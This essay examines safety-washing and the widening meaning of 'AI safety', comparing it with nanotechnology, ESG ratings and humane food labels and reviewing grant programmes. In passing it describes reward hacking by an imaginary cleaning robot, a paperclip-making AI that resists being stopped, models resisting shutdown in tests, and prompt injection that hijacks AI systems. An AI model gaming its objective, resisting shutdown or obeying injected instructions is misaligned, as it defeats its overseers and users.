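# Safety-washing and the widening meaning of "AI safety"

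## What "AI safety" has meant and what counts as safety-washing

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. The phrase has two common senses. The narrow sense covers catastrophes from highly capable AI, such as people losing control of a system or someone using one to kill on a mass scale. The broad sense covers any harm from AI systems, including bias, unreliable answers, weak security and harm to users.

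Since the mid-2010s, the phrase "AI safety" has attracted money and prestige, and more foundations, start-ups, AI companies and academics have used it for more kinds of work. Critics say that some of them pass off ordinary product development as a contribution to safety. They call this safety-washing, after greenwashing, which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Whether the meaning of "AI safety" has widened and whether the widening misleads people are separate questions, because a label can widen without misleading anyone and people can be misled without any widening. A third question is whether the widening harms work on catastrophic risk.

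### From "friendly AI" to the Bletchley summit

Concern about the dangers of advanced AI predates the term "AI safety". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first meant to build an advanced AI and later turned to the dangers of one. Yudkowsky called the goal "friendly" AI, meaning a system that on the whole acts for humanity's benefit. In the best-known illustration of what could go wrong, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine with the trivial goal of making paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anybody who tries to stop it. The argument is that almost any goal gives a capable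 system reasons to gather resources and avoid interference. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide public, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have helped research and funding grow later.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how a set of arguments became a field. The paper describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This community drew on effective altruism (a movement concerned with how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future carries great moral weight) and the study of existential risk (threats of human extinction or something comparably bad). Four activities sustain it: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. For example, a computer science student might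 read *Superintelligence* with a campus group, find the forums, take a job building language models, and spend the evenings on papers about making them safe. People who already cared about extinction thus chose the problems and recruited newcomers, and among themselves they could use "AI safety" in the narrow sense without having to say so.

In *Alignment and safety part one*, David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, recalls that the phrase "AI safety" caught on around 2015. He sees its adoption as an effort to make work on extinction respectable by broadening it to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one insider's reading of other people's motives, but it fits the paper he cites as an example.

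Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for working machine-learning researchers. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

- The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. It then knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route (a side effect), or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
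- The objective may be right but too costly to check often. The robot cannot ask the office staff about every stray object before throwing it out, which is the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective may be right and the learning may still go wrong. The robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or carries office habits onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

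"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that accidents could be discussed without bringing in superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. It supported work on privacy, security and fairness but treated it as separate. The field's most influential early agenda therefore fits neither sense of "AI safety". It is broader than preventing catastrophes because it includes accidents as minor as a broken vase, but it is narrower than the wider sense because it leaves out bias and deliberate misuse.

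The same year, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, made AI safety a focus area, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Some of those worried about extinction soon found the term too broad. Krueger recalls that they popularised "AI existential safety" to keep the meaning from widening. Others switched to "AI alignment", the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

Governments then gave the phrase official standing. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that focused on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and their possible dangers. This was close to the narrow sense of "AI safety", but the meaning later widened. The International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts produced in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, covers loss of control and biological attack, but also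 bias, privacy, copyright, the labour market and the environment (Dobbe, 2025, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*). *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) suggests that this breadth arose because the gravity of the possible catastrophes made the phrase prominent, and it became the heading for the full range of risks.

Prominence also had a downside. According to Krueger, the Trump administration and technology interests conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" and used the confusion to dismiss it, and some organisations responded by rebranding their work as "AI security". Britain's AI Safety Institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

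### Three definitions of safety-washing

The word "safetywashing" entered discussions of AI risk through *Safetywashing*, a short 2022 post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early AI risk community gathered. The post opens with the oil company Chevron, which spends little to maintain a butterfly preserve in California and many millions to advertise it. It predicts that as alignment work attracts more resources, more people will have reason to misrepresent their projects as helpful to alignment. Its one example from AI is a start-up that was training models to operate every software interface in the world and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The post based this example only on the company's website, without input from anyone who worked there, and acknowledged that it might be missing something. One commenter remembered hearing the word often in 2018 in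 AI ethics circles, among people who were mostly concerned with issues other than extinction.

Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety washing*, defined the term more fully as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company. A company might choose whichever approach to safety suits it, or show off a safety team to journalists while giving the team little power. It might also use "safety" to mean that its model is unbiased and not hateful. Vaintrob expected safety-washing to make people lose track of what matters, mistakenly work for or fund harmful companies, and relax when they should not. Companies that already get credit for safety would also have less reason to earn it.

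A commenter on that post pointed out that it is hard to show that a given company is doing AI safety wrong, because nobody yet knows the correct approach. By contrast, anyone can look up a firm's carbon emissions or inspect how it treats its animals.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's safety with its general capabilities, such as reasoning, recalling facts and writing code, which researchers can measure. Its key idea is differential safety progress, which means improvement in safety beyond what a general gain in capabilities would bring. Safetywashing occurs when people mistake a technique for safety research although it improves safety no more than it improves the model's other properties. This can happen "intentionally or not".

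These definitions classify some real cases differently. Suppose a developer trains a larger model that makes fewer factual errors, and announces a safety improvement. If users do come to less harm, Vaintrob's definition may not apply, because the product is safer. Under Ren and colleagues' definition it is still safetywashing, because the gain came with scale and would have arrived without any safety research. The 2022 post falls somewhere between the two. It gives the example of hotel signs asking guests to reuse towels. The post's guess is that the signs probably help the environment a little and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care, though hotels might worry less about wasted water if utilities were cheaper. On that view, something counts as washing because of the gap between the portrayal and the benefit.

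To keep this common element, safety-washing could be defined as presenting work, products or companies as contributing more to safety than they do, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Leaving out intent makes the claim easier to test because nobody has to prove what someone was thinking. Critics would still have to find out what the audience believed, which they seldom do. The meaning of "safety-washing" is also widening. *Safety Washing* (2026), a paper on language models in medicine, law and education, applies the term whenever current tests systematically overestimate a model's safety.

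### Telling expansion from washing

Category expansion happens when people apply a label to a wider range of things. There are four possibilities, depending on whether "AI safety" has expanded beyond its narrow sense and whether the audience is misled.

| | Audience understands what the work does | Audience overrates what the work does for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Label keeps its earlier range | Ordinary use: a laboratory studies how to keep control of advanced systems and calls this AI safety | Washing without expansion: a company publicises its team on loss of control but gives the team no say in decisions |
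| Label covers new kinds of work | Honest expansion: a firm sells a test for biased hiring software as AI safety and describes it accurately | Washing by expansion: a developer calls a general improvement in its model a safety advance |

Training on human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones people prefer, counts as AI safety without stretching the term. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, helped to develop the technique, and it can make harmful answers rarer. But people also like clever assistants, and Ren and colleagues found that scores for pleasing users rise with general capabilities. A company that reports fewer dangerous answers is describing a safety gain, but if it reports only that users prefer the new model and calls that alignment, its claim belongs in the top right of the table.

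Calling a filter that keeps sexual material away from children "AI safety" expands the term beyond its narrow sense, but this is usually honest because parents know what they are getting. It would become safety-washing if the company cited the filter as evidence that it could control its most powerful systems.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email so that an AI system reading it obeys the attacker instead of the user. Start-ups sell firewalls against it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* would classify such a product as security, because it defines safety as avoiding unintended harm without an adversary. Ren and colleagues treat security as one area of safety. Under the narrow sense of "AI safety", the answer depends on the system being protected, since hijacking one with access to a power grid could be catastrophic, unlike hijacking a shopping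 assistant. A buyer who wants a firewall and gets one has no complaint if it is marketed as AI safety, but an investor who believes that the purchase helps prevent loss of control may have one.

The hardest of the four cases to classify is GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search does not reveal the answers. The difficulty was intended to allow realistic experiments in scalable oversight, where people must supervise a model that knows more than they do. A researcher might hold the model fixed and test whether some procedure, such as a debate between two copies of the model, helps a non-expert reach the truth. That is an ordinary use of the "AI safety" label, and it continues a problem from the 2016 list. But a higher score on the same questions shows mainly that a model knows more science, and Ren and colleagues complain that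 "scalable oversight" has increasingly come to describe work on improving performance in mathematics. Which cell GPQA belongs in therefore depends on what a researcher does with it and how they describe that work.

### The dispute over the original meaning

People who say the term "AI safety" has been diluted assume it once had a purer meaning, but three groups disagree about what that meaning was. If the original meaning was broad, applying the term to the children's filter and the firewall would not expand it.

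Many researchers regard catastrophic risk as the core of AI safety, and this view has some historical support. Even *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), which rejects the view, concedes that it is as old as the phrase "AI safety". But the paper supports this only weakly, with a passage in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's institute) explains why early research on alignment should have priority. The passage shows what one early group cared about but does not establish when the phrase was first used.

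For system-safety engineers, "safety" was a technical term used for decades in nuclear power, aviation and defence before AI companies weakened it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this "safety revisionism". In the older practice, a society first decides how much risk it will accept. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, for example, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system, in a particular setting, stays within the limit. At the strictest of the standard levels, a protective system may fail no more than 0.01% of the times it is needed.

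Khlaaf and Myers West find that AI companies' documents use safety terms without following the practices those terms refer to. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework describes using a safety case to set a target, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. Other developers offer to show that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define the term or give a number. "Red-teaming" once meant staging an attack to test whether an organisation could detect and repel it, but now often means prompting a model to see how it responds.

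Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, adds that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, and that more reliable software is not necessarily safer. On these grounds, AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece that quotes him, accused the Bletchley summit of safety-washing, and specifically the people warning about existential risk. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, also start from safety science, and count both social injustice and speculative long-term existential risk as later additions to the concept.

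The engineers make a good case about the word "safety", but that does not mean they owned the phrase "AI safety", which became the name of a field largely through people worried about superintelligence.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think choosing a useful concept matters more than the history. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. One argument is that this definition explains what the field's recognised topics have in common. Work on interpreting models or making them robust applies to present systems as much as future ones, and a language model's hate speech and bomb-making instructions both result from what was in its training text. They also argue that a broad field would reduce harm more effectively because it would judge each project on its merits. They warn that a narrow definition can even help safety-washing,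 since developers could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation now. The title of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) suggests that they want a broad field too. In *What is Safety?* (2026), De, Lima and Zou are warier of the word "safety" itself, and caution scholars against lending legitimacy to companies' versions of it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risk. They argue that such work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not. This holds if funders rank projects by expected harm reduced, but people who fear dilution have in mind busy funders who cannot easily compare projects and rely on labels. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test is also based on a project's aims, so a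 sincere researcher whose method merely makes models more capable would pass it. Ren and colleagues would exclude that researcher, because they define the field by goals that one can separate empirically from general capabilities.

How people used the term in 2015 can't settle which concept of AI safety is best. But the narrow sense is the useful baseline for judging whether catastrophic-risk work loses money or staff, because such a loss would be just as real if the engineers were right about what the word means.

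### How a wider label could harm work on catastrophic risk

The fear of dilution rests on a causal chain. The "AI safety" label brings grants, jobs, customers or political goodwill, so more people claim it. Funders, conference reviewers and journalists begin to accept weaker connections to safety. Donors and graduates choosing jobs then learn less from the label. Finally, catastrophic-risk work loses money, people or attention to other work under the same name, which is called crowding out.

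Any of these steps could fail. Reviewers might become stricter as more people claim to work on safety. Specialist funders might judge proposals by their content rather than their label. Newcomers might bring in money that would never have gone to catastrophic risk, in which case work on catastrophic risk would get a smaller share of the total even as its own budget grew. The label can also lose value, as the move to "security" suggests, and opportunists would then go elsewhere.

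Ren and colleagues propose three ways safetywashing happens. The first is safety by association, where work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher counts as safety work by default, even if it would look like ordinary capabilities research under other names. The second is public relations, where companies under public or regulatory pressure describe capability gains in safety terms. The third is grant applications, where researchers frame their projects to appeal to funders who care about safety. All three are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure them. Its data concern how closely safety tests track capabilities, and it includes no count of company statements, no sample of grant applications and no comparison of how reviewers treat the same work under different names.

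Shazeda Ahmed, lead author of the study of the field's culture, gives a different account of which work is losing out. She says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that the belief in building human-surpassing AI to solve social problems receives far more funding than work on the everyday harms AI already causes. She is objecting to funding for a vision of AI as well as for safety research, so her claim does not directly contradict the fear of dilution. It does mean that one observer can see a grant as a diversion from catastrophic risk while another sees it as a small correction. Deciding between them requires figures for where the money went and where it would otherwise have gone.

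## How other labels widened when money followed them

Other labels attracted money before "AI safety" did, and researchers have studied what happened to them. The closest match is nanotechnology. A few people with a dramatic vision of the future made the word famous, governments funded the field with billions of dollars, and firms and scientists doing quite different work adopted the label. Responsible investing and humane food are looser comparisons. In each case, a lot depends on how easy it is to claim the label without doing the work.

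### The cost of claiming a label

Suppose a funder wants to support projects that are committed to preventing AI catastrophes but cannot easily tell which ones are. Each project knows how committed it is and decides whether to call itself AI safety. Economists would treat that decision as a signal. The funder can learn from it only if committed and uncommitted projects decide differently, which happens only if uncommitted projects would lose more than they gain by claiming the label.

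Suppose the label brings a project $2 million, and an uncommitted project can claim it by spending $0.5 million on a rewritten proposal, some new web pages and a part-time adviser. That project comes out $1.5 million ahead, so it claims the label. Committed projects claim it too, so the funder can't use the label to tell which projects are committed.

Now suppose the funder asks for something harder to fake, such as two years of published results on keeping control of advanced systems. A committed project has most of this already and spends $0.3 million on the rest. An uncommitted project would have to hire a research team for $2.5 million, and would lose $0.5 million on the deal. It stays away. The label separates the two kinds of project when:

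cost to a committed project < value of the label < cost to an uncommitted project

More money raises the middle term. If the label comes to be worth $3 million and the funder keeps the same test, the uncommitted project gains $0.5 million by hiring the team, and the separation breaks down. A test that worked while a field was poor can fail once the field is rich, even if nobody has lowered the standard. (In this example the funder at least gets two years of research out of it. With the cheap label it gets web pages.)

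Dilution can also limit itself. In the cheap-label example, say the funder values a committed project at $2 million and an uncommitted one at nothing. If the funder knows what share of the claimants are committed, it will pay each claimant only that share of $2 million, which is $1 million when half are committed and $0.5 million when a quarter are. Claiming the label costs an uncommitted project $0.5 million, so no more of them join once the share falls to a quarter. But by then each committed project gets $0.5 million instead of $2 million. If the funder doesn't notice the newcomers and keeps paying $2 million, nothing stops more from joining.

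The model assumes that money should reward commitment. A sincere project with a useless method can easily pass the test, so even a label that perfectly separated committed projects from the rest would not show that their work helps. The model also assumes that committed projects want the label, but in nanotechnology many of the firms with the strongest claim to it did not want it.

### How nanotechnology widened

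The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the term "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for advanced capabilities based on molecular assemblers, proposed devices that would guide chemical reactions by positioning molecules with atomic precision. Around 2000 the United States and the European Union made nanotechnology a strategic priority and increased its funding tenfold over five years, according to Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley in *Hedging Your Bets*. By then the usual definition was much wider than Drexler's. It covered the control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which included much research already under way.

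*Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) followed five communities in the field from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials formed the core, while service providers, entrepreneurs and scientists were on the periphery. Grodal separates a field's social boundary, roughly who belongs to it, from its symbolic boundary, roughly what its name covers.

The core communities first widened both boundaries to attract money and cultural standing. The money drew in peripheral groups, some of which widened the definition further to make the field grow. This threatened the core communities' identity and access to resources, so they tried to narrow the definition and used the narrower version to police who could claim membership. Peripheral groups that felt little attachment to the field kept pursuing their own interests, whether or not the definition still matched the membership.

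In nanotechnology, insiders began widening the term because it paid, though people who fear dilution tend to blame outsiders. David Krueger's recollection that people adopted "AI safety" to make work on extinction respectable fits the same pattern. So does the later attempt to narrow the term to "AI existential safety". Grodal studied only one field, however, so the sequence may not be typical. The insiders were also an alliance of futurists and officials with a budget to defend, and the two groups may not have wanted the same narrow definition.

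The American government's budget office wrote a definition of nanotechnology to decide which programmes to count as federal nanotechnology spending, according to the National Academies' *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). The official definition later covered matter of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres "where unique phenomena enable novel applications". In *A better nanotechnology definition*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, lamented this as giving up and blamed the coalition that had formed to share out the money.

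The definition used to count spending on a field also affects the total. Congress appropriated about $21.8 billion for nanotechnology research between 2000 and fiscal year 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*. Some of that money presumably paid for chemistry and materials science that would have happened under other names, so the total overstates how much new work the label produced. Totals for "AI safety" can mislead in the same way.

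### Who used the nanotechnology label

Between 2004 and 2006, Granqvist and her co-authors interviewed 59 executives from 51 firms connected with nanotechnology in North America and northern Europe. More than three-quarters of the firms were start-ups. They picked about a third of the firms at random from nanotechnology directories and found the rest through referrals. They then checked each firm's products, patents and public documents to see whether it really worked at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, and found that 31 of the 51 did.

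Just over a third of the executives claimed the label outright. A quarter kept their distance from it, for example by asking directories to remove their firms, and almost 40% hedged. One chief executive, whose company the researchers call Advanced NanoSupply, used the full name with some audiences and the initials ANS with others. She explained that nobody gets excited about chemical technology, but that with audiences such as investors she was also managing the negative associations of an emerging market.

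| | Firm works at the nanoscale | Firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who claimed the label | 46% | 25% |
| Executives who hedged or kept their distance | 54% | 75% |

Granqvist and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a firm's capabilities and its executives' labeling strategy, but with only 59 people, that is weak evidence that no link exists. Executives of capable firms claimed the label more often, and the reported test statistic implies that a pattern at least this uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time if capability made no difference. It is safer to conclude that the label was a poor guide to a firm's capabilities, since a quarter of the executives whose firms lacked the technology claimed the label, and more than half of those whose firms had the technology did not.

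In an earlier, larger count, Jennifer Woolley, one of the three researchers, went through five nanotechnology directories. She found that only 298 of the 1,682 firms listed, about 18%, had nanotechnology capabilities.

Under the signalling argument, firms could easily claim the label because outsiders had few ways to check. Granqvist and colleagues note that a venture capitalist might lack the skill to judge whether a chemicals firm's claim was technically sound. Nanotechnology was defined in units of length, which a laboratory can measure, but this precise definition did not help people who had no means of applying it.

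The capable firms that avoided the label are harder to fit into the argument. Their executives worried about what the word had come to suggest. One, who used no nanotechnology label for his energy company, thought the word would signal that it had no products to sell. Another, who hedged on the label, complained that the accepted definition covered "all the topics on earth from love-making of elephants to ship building". For these firms, the label had a drawback unrelated to faking, and it grew worse as others misused the word. When such firms leave, the remaining claimants are less capable on average, so the label becomes an even less reliable sign of capability.

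*An Ecology of Social Categories* (Pontikes and Hannan, 2014) offers a formal theory in which loose categories get looser and strict ones get stricter. People decide whether something belongs to a category by comparing it with what already carries the name, so every untypical member makes the next one easier to admit, as when makers of processed food began to call their products "natural". When members of a category also belong to many others, observers rely less on what a thing is like when they decide what to call it. Nanotechnology, for example, came to overlap with organic chemistry, molecular biology and semiconductor physics.

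Grodal's history of nanotechnology seems to contradict this, because the core of the field tried to tighten its definition after a period of loosening. But Pontikes and Hannan model people who classify things without much coordination, and do not assume that anyone enforces a definition. Nanotechnology had officials with a budget and a reason to exclude people. Whether "AI safety" keeps loosening may depend on whether anyone has similar power over the term and wants to use it.

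### Whether the original work lost money

In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) argued that the broad definition of nanotechnology let specialists from many fields attach the glamour of the original vision to unrelated research. He argued that the resulting coalition misunderstood and distrusted that vision, obscured it, and feared that talk of its dangers would alarm the public. By then he had given up on the word and called his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

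The spending record is at least consistent with his complaint. When The New Atlantis, an American magazine on technology and society, covered the dispute some years later, none of the federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the basic exploratory experiments that the National Research Council recommended in 2006.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to crowding out, but the record does not show that the wider label caused the loss, so the case may not predict what will happen to work on AI catastrophes. Many of the scientists who controlled the money doubted that molecular assemblers could work, and Drexler's account of their distrust suggests that they might have refused to fund assemblers under any name. Congress might also have appropriated very little for nanotechnology without the broad coalition, in which case Drexler's programme lost its share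 of a budget that would not otherwise have existed. Settling the question would require knowing how much money assembler researchers would have received if "nanotechnology" had kept its first meaning.

### Why investors may prefer a vague label

In a 2012 paper, Elizabeth Pontikes, then at the University of Chicago, found that venture capitalists placed a higher value on companies that were hard to classify, either because their category was vague or because it overlapped with others, while customers valued such companies less. INSEAD Knowledge's *What Kind of Company is Splunk?* recounts these findings.

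The explanation offered there is that investors have more control than customers. A customer can only take or leave an unclear product, but a venture capitalist who invests gets a say in the company's strategy, so an unclear label may give the investor more flexibility.

Pontikes and William Barnett of Stanford later studied the companies' side of this. They collected the market categories that software companies used in their press releases from 1990 to 2002, covering 456 categories and more than 4,000 organisations. According to Zimmerman's *William Barnett* (2015), loosely defined categories attracted many companies, particularly ones with money behind them, but also lost many. Companies that left one loose category were more likely than others to enter another. Barnett's explanation is that a firm in a strict category, such as applications security, has to build skills that suit only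 that category, which gives it a reason to stay. A firm in a loose category such as "enterprise software" only has to sell to large businesses.

If "AI safety" works like a loose software category, many of the firms that adopt it will drop it when another term looks more promising. Eventually fewer firms would be stretching its meaning, but that would not recover grants already spent. Software companies were looking for buyers, though, and academics or charities may change labels for other reasons.

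The venture capitalists in these studies may understand exactly what a start-up does and like that its label will still fit after a change of plan. An AI company that calls itself a safety company can move from testing models to selling firewalls without changing its description, and its backers may see this as an advantage. If so, the label has expanded, in the previous section's sense, without misleading the investors. A job applicant or journalist who sees only the label is in a worse position. So is a charitable donor, who usually has no board seat and therefore less control than a venture capitalist.

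A loosely defined label also makes it harder to establish a new one that splits off from it. In a separate study, Pontikes used a program to find when each category name first appeared in more than 260,000 software press releases, and used patents to identify companies with very novel inventions. According to Chicago Booth's *The Key to Balance?*, novel inventions led companies to create new categories only when their existing categories were well defined. "Collaboration software" broke away from videoconferencing because people knew what videoconferencing was. "Partner relationship management" failed to break away from customer relationship management because few people were sure what the older term included. People who want a separate name for work on catastrophic risk could meet the same obstacle, because "AI existential safety" is informative only to people who already know what ordinary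 "AI safety" leaves out.

### Green, humane and responsible

Shoppers, like Pontikes's customers, have no control over the product. Eggs may be sold in a carton with the words "all natural" and a drawing of a rustic farm even when the hens live in industrial conditions, a practice campaigners call humane-washing. *Beware safety washing* cites a survey by a food marketing firm in which more than half of consumers said claims about animal welfare and naturalness made them more likely to buy meat, dairy and eggs. What people intend to buy often differs from what they buy, but the survey gives producers an obvious reason to change their packaging before they improve conditions for their animals.

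The post suggests that green labels can misdirect people's attention as well as their purchases. Someone who persuades a group to eat local food may feel that progress is being made against the environmental damage from farming, although the distance food travels is not the main problem. This harm is plausible, but the post offers it as an illustration and doesn't measure whether it happens.

There is better data for finance, where investors use environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria to pick companies they regard as responsible. In the 1980s, ESG ratings served a small clientele that included religious organisations. By 2020, investors with more than $100 trillion in combined assets had signed a commitment to take ESG information into account, and the large financial data companies had bought many of the early rating firms. Funds that invested according to the ratings also saw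 sizeable inflows.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the same 924 firms, mainly for 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they had no linear relation. Agreement was weakest on governance, with an average of 0.30. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will default, correlate at 0.99.

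To find out why the agencies disagreed, the researchers sorted their 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They then estimated how each agency combined its category scores into a final rating, and worked out how much of the disagreement came from each of three sources.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
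| Scope | One agency counts lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Both count lobbying and labour practices, but one gives labour more importance | 6% |

These shares depend on how the researchers sorted the indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope. But they got consistent results with a classification from an accounting standards body, and very similar ones with data for 2017.

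Most arguments about the meaning of "AI safety" are about scope, such as whether the term covers bias and prompt injection or only catastrophes. If AI safety resembles ESG, agreeing on scope would remove less than half of the confusion. Two funders could agree that only loss of control counts and still rank the same company differently, because one looks at how often its models resist shutdown in tests and the other looks at whether its safety team can delay a release.

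Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a firm that did well with an agency in one category tended to do well with the same agency in the others. After allowing for the firm and the category, this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. It resembles what Ren and colleagues call safety by association, in which a famous team's work counts as safety by default. The ESG result shows that professional assessors with detailed data can behave this way, but not that reviewers of AI research do.

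A label can become this unreliable without anyone lying. Investors, not the rated companies, pay the ESG agencies, so a company cannot shop around for a flattering rating as borrowers sometimes do with credit ratings. The agencies disagree largely because they measure different things. However, the study covers a mature market at one point in time. It does not show that ratings agreed more when less money was involved, so it cannot show that money caused the disagreement.

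Berg and colleagues favour common disclosure rules for companies and a shared list of categories, so that investors can see where two ratings differ, but they do not call for a single official rating. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that standardising the ratings would entrench an imperfect measure, leave it open to manipulation by firms and discourage improvements. They also think that the noisy ratings carry some information, particularly about stock returns.

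The equivalent for "AI safety" would be to let anyone use the label but require them to publish what they did, what it cost and which harm it was meant to prevent. An official definition carries the risk seen in nanotechnology, where the body that wrote the definition also tallied the funding.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A regulator can require a fund that calls itself sustainable to keep, say, 80% of its money in qualifying assets, and can then check the list of holdings. People will argue over which assets qualify, but everyone can see what the fund owns. There is no similar check for research on AI catastrophes, where success means that no catastrophe happens, and years without one would not show which projects had helped prevent it.

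ESG differs less from AI safety than fund holdings would suggest, since ESG has no agreed outcome either. Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, gives this as the reason ESG ratings will keep diverging while credit ratings agree. A default either happens or does not, but what counts as "responsible" behaviour depends partly on values, as does the choice between a broad and a narrow sense of "AI safety". AI safety is still further from credit than ESG is in this respect.

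An auditor of AI safety could still check inputs, such as how many people work on loss of control and what authority they have. These are hard to fake, so they would help distinguish committed companies from others. But, as in the signalling example, they would not show whether those companies' methods work.

These cases most strongly support the first step in the feared causal chain. As money entered nanotechnology, people claimed the label, including some who didn't have the technology. The directories also support the later step, in which a label stops informing the people who rely on it. The evidence on gatekeepers is mixed, because venture capitalists sometimes accepted weak claims while the core of the field grew stricter. AI safety may also have better gatekeepers than nanotechnology did, because a specialist foundation that reads proposals closely is harder to mislead than an investor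 with a directory. How much this matters depends on what share of the money comes from such foundations.

Only Drexler's case supports the last step, in which the original work loses out. The most striking fact in that case is that the federal contribution was zero, but this has at least two explanations, and only one involves the label.

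## What money labelled "AI safety" pays for

Funders of AI safety research usually write down what they will pay for, have reviewers compare the proposals, and publish a list of winners. These records show what the label covers more fully than a directory of firms does, because readers can compare the rules with the winning projects.

### What funders asked for

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, for a grant competition. Its rules, in *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), allowed any research that aimed to make AI "more robust and/or beneficial" and excluded work with the usual goal of making AI more capable. Applicants could study how to keep control of a running system, but also privacy, liability law, autonomous weapons or how a society with few jobs could flourish. The institute gave priority to research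 that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. Work on near-term problems could get the same priority if it looked like a first step towards long-term solutions.

Applicants did not have to describe their work as "AI safety" to get a grant. The rules did not use the phrase, although Musk had used it when he pledged the money. Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000, described the competition as a search for proposals on reducing AI risk. By August, the institute was calling the winners "AI safety research teams" in its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), and its website now lists the round as the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

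The US National Science Foundation (NSF) made safety the focus of its own 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, which it ran with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system uses machine learning, as a self-driving car does. Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and show how they would prove or test it. NSF also excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. This rule is close to the idea of differential safety progress, and it came a year before Ren and colleagues published their paper.

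NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. Two years later Open Philanthropy, which had helped to pay for the NSF programme, announced its own call, worth about $40 million over five months. The *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* listed 21 research areas, starting with adversarial machine learning. One area was jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Research on deliberate attacks of this kind was therefore ineligible for the NSF programme but near the top of Open Philanthropy's list.

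The 2025 call also shows that a funder can recruit widely without loosening its definition of safety. In the version that Narayanan (2025) circulated at Auburn University, Open Philanthropy listed the topics that applicants would have to work on, but encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" them. It said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do useful work.

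The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, uses the word "resilience" for a programme that includes AI safety as one of its four areas. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), lists them: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that the foundation now sees alignment as one part of the problem.

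| Funder and year | Sum | Eligible work | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $6 million planned | Making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" | A priority, but not required |
| NSF, 2023 | $20 million planned over two years | Precisely stated safety properties with evidence that they hold | Absent from the programme description |
| Open Philanthropy, technical research, 2025 | About $40 million planned | 21 areas, including jailbreaks and tests of control over models | Implied by several areas |
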